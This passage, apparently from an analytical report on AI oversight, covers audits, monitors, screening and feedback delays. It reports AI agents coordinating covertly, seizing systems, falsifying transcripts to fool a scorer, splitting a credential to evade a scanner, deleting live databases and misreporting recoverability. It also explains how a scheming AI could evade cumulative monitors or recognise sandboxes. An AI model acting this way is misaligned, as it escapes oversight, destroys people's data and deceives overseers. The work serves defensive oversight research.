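Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information that only the others could use. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced to it.

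These judgements are tentative. The investigators say it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were or how much of the coordination helped. During the period studied, the agents never found the general trick they were looking for, although the scorer did not actually run the check they were trying to fool.

Joint action also made the warning signs harder to understand. OpenAI says that one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

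But the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents were exchanging messages again. These are some of the missed signs Axios reported. People at OpenAI had seen both the messages and the break-in, but nobody responsible for the response had connected the two.

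Rebuilding the store looked like a repair that works in a threshold case, but there was also a ratchet. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while the earlier message board was in use, and in one of the model's training runs the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Deleting the old messages did not undo what the model had learned.

The actions also came from different models. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control. Reviewers who read everything one agent did, or even everything one model did, would have seen only part of what happened. OpenAI says this incident played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it did prompt the search that uncovered the company's role.

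#### What it cost to read it all

The investigation also shows roughly what it costs to review a large joint action as one item. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits, which they used for the review, and they still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

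Those agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but said they might have missed them. The transcripts were also not completely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them while testing ways to fool the scorer.

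OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check what the company told them, so the account of the missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a different problem that followed the same pattern. OpenAI had paused staff access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods after the model repeatedly got around its restrictions.

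In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner blocked its command because it contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised parts and joined them later, so the scanner never saw the whole credential. OpenAI concludes that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

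This was a joint failure for the scanner because it checked each command separately. A person would have had much less trouble catching it, because the model openly told the user that it was trying to get around the scanner.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops, rather than each action separately, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instructions or a safety restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. This gives people a chance to act before the last step.

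OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. Others might give a higher rating to one of the missed actions, a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine and failed only because it timed out. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions, the main drawback of a monitor like this.

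Monitoring one session at a time would not show what hundreds of sessions were doing together. After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and began to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If on-call teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

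OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but it is easier to catch an attack after studying it. Staff had also let the test continue after receiving an alert on June 27.

### Do more steps mean more chances to catch the AI?

Random audits offer some hope of catching long plans. If a plan takes 50 steps and reviewers recognise any step they read, auditing a random 2% of steps has about a 64% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic has argued that detecting a few attempts is enough. The agents at OpenAI left traces for more than two months, and staff noticed several.

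But no single step has to be clearly bad. If reviewers recognise a step as bad only 1% of the time, the audit's chance of catching the plan falls from 64% to about 1%, and reading every step would raise it only to about 40%. If harmless actions also look just as suspicious 1% of the time, 10,000 of them will produce about 100 false alarms, while the plan's 50 steps will produce half an alarm on average, and reviewers could not tell which alarm was real.

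Weak evidence can add up if someone keeps a running total. Suppose an AI with a harmful plan is 1.2 times as likely as a well-behaved one to take each step, and the steps are independent pieces of evidence. One step barely changes the odds that the AI has a harmful plan, but 50 steps multiply them by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which would turn a one-in-10,000 suspicion into nearly even odds. A reviewer who approves each step and forgets the slight doubt it raised can't add up the evidence. A 2% audit provides little evidence to add up, since it checks only one of the 50 steps on average.

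An AI that knew about the running total could take only steps that a well-behaved AI would take just as often. Each step would then multiply the odds of misbehavior by 1, so the total would be unchanged after all 50. Reviewers could still find evidence in how the steps fit together, but only by looking at them together.

This restriction would make the AI's task harder, because it would have to reach its goal using only ordinary actions. How much harder depends on what the AI is allowed to do. An AI working on a large software project has many ordinary choices, including all the ones its overseer doesn't care about, while an AI that can only approve or refuse invoices has very few. The optimistic argument is therefore much stronger where developers have narrowed the AI's options, and weak for an AI that writes code freely for months.

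OpenAI found little evidence that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. The agents therefore probably left far more for people to notice than an AI hiding from people would, so the attack doesn't show how many chances people would get to catch a careful AI.

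## Errors too frequent to check and too costly to learn from

Unlike a joint failure, double-booking a surgeon is easy to recognise from a single action. It is a medium-stakes error, which happens too often for people to check every action and is too damaging for the system to learn by repeating it.

### Two inequalities

The definition needs six quantities:

- C is the cost of reviewing one action.
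- e is the share of actions that are errors.
- D is the damage that one error does.
- p is the share of actions that reviewers audit at random.
- m is the number of errors that developers need as examples to retrain the system.
- A is the most that the organisation can accept losing while the system learns.

An error is medium-stakes if both of these hold:

C > eD

mD/p > A

Errors are too frequent to check when reviewing every action costs more than the errors do. They are too costly to learn from when they do too much damage before an audit finds enough of them. An audit that samples a share p of actions finds m errors only after about m/p have happened.

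In a fictional example, a company's AI agent makes 100,000 changes a month to customers' computer systems. Reviewing a change takes an engineer an hour and costs $100. One change in a thousand is an error, and each error costs $50,000. Reviewing every change would cost $10 million a month and prevent $5 million of harm. Auditing 2% of the changes would find two errors a month. If the developers need 30 examples, they would wait 15 months, during which 1,500 errors would do $75 million of harm.

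The error rate does not appear in the second inequality. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the monthly harm would fall to $500,000, but collecting 30 examples would take 150 months and still cost $75 million.

A higher audit rate reduces the cost of learning. Reviewers have to read about 30,000 changes to find 30 errors, which costs $3 million at any audit rate, but they would finish in about nine days if they read every change. If 30 examples would fix the problem, the company should review every change until it finds them. So p in the second inequality should be the highest audit rate that the company can staff, even if only briefly.

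In practice this may not be very high. Full review would take about 625 full-time engineers, compared with 12 or 13 for the 2% audit. The errors may also have several causes. If there are ten equally common causes and each needs 30 examples, full review would have to last three months and would cost $30 million.

### What agents' mistakes have cost

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In July 2025, an agent on the software platform Replit deleted one during a declared freeze on changes, then told the user that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback restored it. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a database and its automatic backups. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held. In April,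 an agent at PocketOS used an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume that also held the backups, though the hosting provider had its own backups.

All three companies recovered their data from somewhere the agent could not reach. The lasting cost at DataTalks.Club seems to have been small. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites an account by the owner, who says in the title that he now pays 10% more for Amazon's cloud service. The paper also cites a news report of an agent that erased months of work by deleting a television show's entire edit weeks before release.

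Others recovered less. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Where the outcome was known, 40% were unrecoverable and 23% were total losses. D therefore depends heavily on whether somebody kept a separate copy, and the same mistake can take an afternoon to fix or put a company out of business.

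*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates nearly 60% of the coding-agent incidents it analyses as high or critical. About 31% involved lost data, and 48 incidents cost money directly, mostly because agents ordered more computing resources than the job needed. In one eight-hour session, an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 that did not work.

These figures are shares of reported incidents, and people are more likely to report disasters than small mistakes, so the figures are of little use for estimating e. Researchers have measured error rates in tests, but the tests contain far more hazards than ordinary work. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models database tasks with hidden hazards, such as a vague request to clean up. Depending on the model, 3.0% to 16.8% of trials permanently destroyed protected data, although more than half of all the losses affected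 only a backup copy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 66% of 6,560 test runs finished the task but also did something unsafe, and warns that this is not an incident rate for real use.

An organisation therefore has to measure its own error rate, which takes longer than one might expect. In the example, full review pays for itself if more than 0.2% of changes are errors. After a month in which the audit found two errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.01% to 0.36%, so the company could not tell whether full review was worthwhile. After a year and 24 errors, the range narrows to roughly 0.06% to 0.15%, which is below the 0.2% threshold.

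### Can people review more?

When the load on each reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues followed, reviewers mostly responded by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while the number of changes they commented on stayed at about three a month. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers. Late in the study, the company began to keep up by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of to human reviewers.

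Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and found that the amount submitted by the median regular contributor rose 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Throughout that period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

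Some developers no longer try to check the code that AI agents write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human review of code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research finding that people who do get involved often steer the agent without independently checking its code.

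If output grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, p falls. Suppose the fictional company's agent makes three times as many changes and the engineers still audit the same number. The audit rate drops from 2% to 0.67%, and the harm done while collecting 30 examples rises from $75 million to $225 million.

### Screening by risk

The cheap automated monitor that helps against sampling failures can help here too, by picking out the riskiest actions for closer review. Suppose 80% of the errors fall in the 5% of changes that the company's monitor rates riskiest. Having engineers read those 5,000 changes costs $0.5 million a month. If they read them before the changes take effect, they prevent 80 errors, or $4 million of harm. The other 20 errors still do $1 million of harm.

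A review is worth paying for when an action's chance of being an error is above C/D, which is 0.2% here. That chance is 1.6% in the flagged group and about 0.02% in the rest, so reviewing the rest would waste money if the only aim were to prevent those errors.

If the engineers review the changes afterwards, they don't directly prevent these errors, but they still collect 30 examples in about 11 days, while the agent does about $2 million of harm. A good screen can therefore turn the medium-stakes errors it catches into ordinary diffuse ones.

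Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives unusually detailed figures for a screen of this kind. In auto mode, another Claude model decides whether risky actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may go ahead. Actions that only read files skip the screen, as do edits inside the project folder, which people can check and reverse later. Everything else, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, goes through a quick yes-or-no check, and anything flagged there gets a second, more careful check. If the screen blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

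Of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, the first check missed 6.6%, and the two checks together missed 17%. The second check is still useful because it cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

The better version depends on D. Suppose the fictional company used these rates and had engineers review everything the screen flagged. Reviews and remaining errors would cost about $1.2 million a month with the quick check alone and about $0.9 million with both checks. If an error cost more than about $78,000, the quick check alone would be cheaper, because its extra false alarms would cost less than the extra errors missed with both checks.

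The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result. In a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these were file edits that never reached the screen. The two results are only partly comparable, since Anthropic measured how accurately the screen classifies the actions it checks. But a company cares about all the harm that gets through, so it should count actions that skip the screen as misses.

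### When the screen repeats the agent's mistakes

A screen's worst weakness is that it may miss the same errors as the system it screens. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same errors. At the fictional company, four errors a month would get through in the first case and 20 in the second.

An agent might delete a live database because it mistook it for a test copy. A screen that uses a similar model and receives the same misleading information could easily make the same mistake and let the deletion through. The screen may therefore catch a much smaller share of errors in use than it did in testing, especially if the test errors were obvious. The table shows how the company's 5% screen would perform if it caught fewer errors than expected.

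| Share of errors caught | Harm prevented per month | Harm left per month | Saving after $0.5 million of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| 20% | $1 million | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| 5%, no better than chance | $0.25 million | $4.75 million | A loss of $0.25 million |

Even a poor screen saves more than it costs here, which is a reason to use one. But the company could see its savings and not realise that most of the harm was still getting through.

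In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the screen counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had already overstepped its permission in all 52 cases, so in these misses the screen seems to have repeated the agent's misjudgement. Anthropic does not report how a screen built on an unrelated model would have done on the same actions.

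Anthropic limits one source of shared mistakes. The screen receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, which could contain hostile instructions. Including the explanations and results made the screen worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, it sometimes lacks facts it needs. If an agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the screen can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

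Different kinds of reviewers can also miss the same errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated screen stopped 89%. The testers did worse as they tired, stopping about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

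The screen missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the screen's, the testers would have caught about 16. Having the testers check everything the screen let through would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is the company's own study of a product it sells. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so careful engineers might do considerably better. The low human score is consistent with what Anthropic sees in real use, where people approve 97% of individual requests. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests people review better when they have fewer, larger things to judge.

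Shared misses also interfere with learning. Suppose the fictional company retrains its agent on the errors that the screen catches, and this removes 90% of them. Errors fall from 100 a month to 28, but the screen misses 20 of those. The unchanged screen now catches 29% of errors instead of 80%.

To find the missed errors, reviewers have to audit some of the changes that the screen marks as safe. Auditing 2% of them costs $190,000 a month and finds one error every two and a half months. Collecting 30 examples would take more than six years and cost $75 million in harm, the same as before the company had a screen. Planting harmless test errors is a quicker way to look for gaps, but the people who plant them have to think of the right kinds.

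A screen that works differently from the agent should share fewer of its mistakes. It could use another developer's model, information that the agent didn't have, or fixed rules. A rule that holds every command to delete a database will do so even if the agent is highly confident that the database is a test copy, but fixed rules cover only the dangers that somebody wrote down.

### Rehearsing where errors are cheap

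The company could instead let the agent make its mistakes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems where errors do almost no damage. This makes D close to zero in the second inequality. If software can detect damage automatically by comparing the sandbox before and after each change, C falls too, and the agent can practise on hundreds of thousands of changes.

Isolation can fail, however. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to test repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. But 614 folders in the test copy were links to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The story relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online, but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic's improperly sealed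 hacking tests failed in a similar way.

A sandbox may also lack the conditions that cause real errors. Hospital staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI that rehearses on digital records could do very well in rehearsal and still make bad decisions on the ward. If half of the fictional company's errors come from situations that its sandbox doesn't contain, even perfect rehearsal would leave $2.5 million of harm a month.

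### Limiting what one action can damage

Another way to reduce D is to restrict the agent's access and keep backups out of its reach. Suppose the company can reverse most errors within an hour, so that each costs $5,000 instead of $50,000. The monthly harm falls to $0.5 million without any review. The 5% screen is then no longer worthwhile, because it would cost $0.5 million to prevent $0.4 million of harm. A designer should therefore work out the limits before deciding how much to review.

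Kaya and colleagues tested both backups and access restrictions. When they ran 22 standard mistakes by script on four database systems, the vendors' recommended minimum backups recovered all the protected data. Restricting access was less reliable. With live agents, the vendors' recommended permissions eliminated the loss of original data on two systems but left it almost unchanged on four others. Those permissions stopped agents from deleting whole tables but still let them delete individual rows, which many ordinary tasks require.

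Agents sometimes got around the restrictions too. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent found and used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table, mostly after the database had refused a request. The models were small, so these rates may not apply to stronger ones. Backups also can't undo a leak, and leaks of secrets made up 17% of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

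### Collecting near misses

A near miss is an error that could have done harm but didn't, because a check blocked it, someone reversed it in time, or the circumstances were lucky. Near misses can serve as training examples without the harm of real accidents. Suppose the fictional company's agent has ten near misses for every harmful error, and reviewers can recognise both. A 2% audit then finds about 22 examples a month instead of two. The developers have 30 examples after about six weeks, by which time the harmful errors have done about $7 million of damage.

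Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one, the agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public website. In the third, someone asked for permission to read billing data, and the agent tried to get full administrative control.

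Near misses are useful only if people record them and they have the same causes as the accidents. Those that a screen blocks are errors it can catch, so they don't help people find the errors it misses. Agents' own reports are also incomplete. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials in which agents caused it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting.

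Public records can add cases that one organisation would rarely see. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records and separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible. Only the harmful events provide evidence about D in the cost model. A researcher's demonstration is also a weaker guide to ordinary errors than a near miss in real work.

### Honest errors and deliberate ones

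Everything so far assumes that the agent is trying to do its job. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, calls failures of this kind mistakes. An AI makes a mistake if a short series of its outputs does harm that the developer did not intend and the AI did not know about. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. If the AI knows about the harm, the paper calls the failure misalignment.

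They use "know" broadly, to cover any cause of the harm that lies in the AI or its training, even one that the AI could not put into words. Misalignment in this sense includes much more than deliberate sabotage. A loan system with a learned bias against some applicants is misaligned, and so, probably, are the agents that overstepped their permission in Claude Code.

For mistakes, Shah and colleagues propose four mitigations:

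- More capable systems make fewer mistakes, which lowers e. As the example showed, this cuts the monthly harm but not the cost of learning from the errors that remain.
- Keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes limits D. It doesn't help much with a $50,000 error, which is nowhere near extreme.
- Shields check that each action is safe before it happens. An AI that cooled data centres had one that kept conditions within a safe range. This works well if someone can write down what is safe, and otherwise it has the same problems as a screen.
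- Staged deployment starts with low-stakes uses and expands as developers fix problems. If the fictional company began with 1,000 changes a month and reviewed them all first, it would pay $100,000 a month and avoid nearly all the harm, but it would need 30 months to collect 30 errors.

They leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely. They use "severe" to mean harm to humanity as a whole, so the argument doesn't cover errors that cost a hospital or a software company millions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses risks from its Claude Mythos Preview model, also excludes "honest mistakes". Both exclusions are reasonable in documents about catastrophe, but people who deploy AI can't rely on either document to handle medium-stakes errors.

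Some remedies work whatever the agent's reasons. Blocking a deletion or keeping a backup the agent can't reach saves the data whether the agent was confused or malicious. Anthropic says the same about its screen, which it tuned to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes.

Screening and rehearsal change the most when an agent is trying to do harm. Honest errors usually have patterns, so a screen that caught 80% of them last month will probably catch a similar share next month if the work stays the same. A harmful agent can choose actions that the screen rates as safe. If it gets all 100 errors past the screen this way, the fictional company loses the full $5 million a month and still pays for 5,000 reviews that catch none of them. The agent could also behave well in a sandbox rehearsal if it recognises the sandbox.

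Tests on past errors can't reveal this weakness, so developers need people who try to beat the screen. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which inserted attacks into records of real coding work. The screen's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The screen also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which is better evidence than improvement on the ones it had studied.

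Random audits can work better against deliberate errors than honest ones, because the company doesn't need 30 examples when one clear case of sabotage is enough reason to withdraw the agent. If the agent makes 100 deliberate errors a month among the changes that the screen considers safe, a 2% audit of those changes will select its first deliberate error after about 50 have occurred on average, which do $2.5 million of harm.

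But the reviewer has to realise that the error was deliberate. A clever saboteur would choose errors that look honest, and telling the two apart may require tests that combine weak signals from many actions. If the company mistakes sabotage for an honest error, it will retrain the agent and put it back to work. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could teach an AI to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. When an error might be deliberate, developers should find out why it happened before they train on it, and restrict the agent's access in the meantime.

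## Damage that becomes permanent before anyone gets feedback

Audits and near misses give developers examples to learn from, but these help only if they arrive in time. Plans to correct AI systems as problems appear assume that people will recognise bad behaviour and train it away before it does lasting damage.

Christiano's low-stakes setting requires a strong version of this, in which all the AI systems in the world together are unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to take control of resources from people.

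Even excellent reviewers can discover a problem too late to prevent permanent damage. Suppose an AI pumps slightly too much water from coastal wells, and this permanently ruins the aquifer after 18 months, but the salt doesn't reach the measuring points until month 24. Anyone who looks at the readings will then know what is wrong, but six months too late to save the aquifer.

### Comparing the delay with the deadline

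A designer can replace the assumption with a test. Count from the first bad action, and let F be the feedback delay, R the time people need to respond once they have the feedback, and P the time to the point of no return. Correction works only if

F + R < P.

If the water company needs a month to change its pumping, the wells fail the test, because 24 + 1 months is more than 18. They would pass with a sensor closer to the sea that detects salt after 12 months.

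P must mark the last moment when stopping still helps, which may be well before the damage is complete. Salt water, for example, can keep moving inland after the pumps stop. If it moves for another four months, P is 14 months rather than 18, and the company has one month to spare with the new sensor.

Comparing averages can also mislead. Suppose feedback takes six months on average and damage becomes permanent after 12 months on average, but the chance of each stays the same from month to month. The damage will then become permanent before feedback arrives about one time in three.

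Sometimes each bad action has its own deadline for correction. Suppose an AI chooses the concrete mix for a builder's 200 houses a year, and a bad mix cracks after four years. Nobody can change the mix once the concrete has set, so the time until the damage is permanent (P) is a few hours, and the time until feedback (F) is four years. The builder will have put up 800 faulty houses before the first one cracks. Retraining the AI can still protect later houses, but the builder has to ask whether it could bear the loss of those 800.

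### What delay costs when losses are recoverable

In learning theory, delayed feedback alone is a fairly manageable problem. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how to adapt a learning method that needs immediate feedback so that it tolerates delay.

The simplest version works like this. If feedback arrives k decisions late, run k copies of the method and let them take turns. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, the feedback on its last decision has arrived, so each copy learns as if there were no delay. Each copy makes T/k decisions and loses at most about ρ√(T/k) compared with the best fixed choice, where ρ is again the most that one decision can cost. The k copies together lose at most about

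k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT).

A delay of 1,000 decisions therefore multiplies the bound by about 32, not 1,000. The loss per decision still shrinks towards zero as the system makes more decisions.

Delay does even less harm if the situations come from a fixed distribution, because it then adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. The added loss is roughly what can go wrong during one waiting period. In the earlier example with a million decisions, a delay of 1,000 would add about 0.1% of everything at stake to a loss of about 0.1%, for a total of about 0.2%. If the delay multiplied the loss instead, the total would be about 3%.

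The later bound by Qiu and colleagues depends on the total delay over all decisions, so very late feedback on a few of them has little effect on it. If 1% of those million decisions wait 1,000 steps for feedback and the rest wait one, the rate is about 0.35%, compared with about 3% if they all wait 1,000. This is reassuring only if the decisions with late feedback are ordinary ones, and the harms that take longest to appear may well be the worst.

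All these results assume that a bad decision does limited damage and leaves later decisions as valuable as before. Suppose the aquifer supplies water worth $1 million a month. If overpumping merely wastes $0.2 million a month until the company corrects it in month 25, the total loss is $5 million, whether people use the aquifer for 50 years or 100. If overpumping ruins the aquifer after 18 months, the company loses $582 million over 50 years and nearly $1.2 billion over 100. Over a longer period, the $5 million becomes a smaller share of the water's total value, while the loss from a ruined aquifer keeps growing. A better learning method can't reduce that loss, because the aquifer is already ruined by the time the company learns of its mistake.

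Slow feedback also means fewer rounds of it, as Greenblatt and Roger pointed out. Suppose each round lets developers halve the rate of some fault. Twelve rounds would cut the rate more than 4,000-fold, which would take a year with monthly feedback and 12 years with yearly feedback. Developers also tend to replace their models within months, so feedback that takes a year to arrive often concerns a model that few people still use. It may still help if the fault came from training methods or data that the developer has kept.

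### How long discovery took in real incidents

Incidents at AI companies give some idea of how large F is in practice. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days after the agent opened the files and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

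The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins during hacking tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from US congressman Greg Casar (2026). The longest delay involved Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, generated about 133 million exchanges on those platforms.

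| What happened | Began | Noticed or stopped | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 9 days |
| An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files | June 18, 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Claude models broke into outside systems during tests | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractor traffic | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months |

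UK AISI was quicker to disclose. In its hacking tests between July 25 and 28, agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute made this public on August 4, 7 to 10 days later, as Casar (2026) noted in an earlier letter. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the tests were meant to examine what they did.

#### Nobody was looking

Almost all the delay in discovering the Anthropic break-ins came before anyone checked the records. Anthropic had those records all along and its review was quick, but it began the review only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar concludes that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

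He was pressing the company for information it had withheld, so he had reason to put the point strongly, but the monitoring figures support him. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the hacking incidents all happened in internal traffic of a kind that the company's monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. At that rate, even if the monitor recognised every bad step it sampled, about 350 bad steps would have to occur for it to have an even chance of sampling one.

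The same commentary describes another case, in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company did not log this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The missing jobs were the first sign of a problem. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the damage itself is the earliest feedback, F can't be shorter than the time the damage takes, and the test fails for anything irreversible.

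#### When the feedback is missing altogether

The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so waiting longer would not have brought any feedback. The company could still look for misuse because it had the raw transcripts. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 conversations the model flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

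This is good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but the review flagged individual conversations, so it might have missed someone who spread a project over many innocent-looking ones. Anthropic similarly argues for keeping more customer data because weapons work can consist of requests that look harmless one by one. If a contractor had learned something dangerous in June 2025, retraining in 2026 could not have undone that.

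The company's risk assessment was also wrong for months. Its February 2026 report did not consider the feedback platforms and rated the risk from its models "very low". The August report corrected February's rating to "low".

The transcripts matter for oversight more generally, because people can only investigate records that someone kept. According to the commentary, Anthropic is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models. That would help against attacks that take a few weeks, but it would have been useless against a lag of three or eleven months.

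#### Why the true lags are probably longer

The lags in the table come only from incidents that people have found. Suppose half of all incidents take one month to discover and half take 24. After watching for a year, an investigator would have found nearly all the quick ones and none of the slow ones, and would conclude that discovery takes a month. Anthropic similarly said that the missing filters implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

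The time it takes to fix a problem, R, adds to the wait. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some were still paused on August 31. Access problems can be much quicker to fix. When an outside tip revealed that contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, although the contractors' route in had been open for several weeks.

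Better detection would not have been enough to prevent some of these harms. A leak can become permanent as soon as someone outside reads the data. That leaves almost no time to respond, so only a check before the action can prevent the damage.

### Harm that builds up across a society

The longest delays may be in harms to society as a whole. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two. In the first, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as lower reported crime or higher life satisfaction. The figures keep improving while the things they were supposed to measure get worse. People gradually lose the ability to check, because their information about the world also comes from these systems. Eventually, giving up AI would mean living somewhat like the Amish, but more extremely, which hardly anyone would choose.

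In Christiano's second scenario, some AI systems seek influence. People see small failures, such as an automated company that disappears with the money, and deal with them. Meanwhile they gradually automate more, until so many systems could fail at once that people could not recover. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a rapid collapse.

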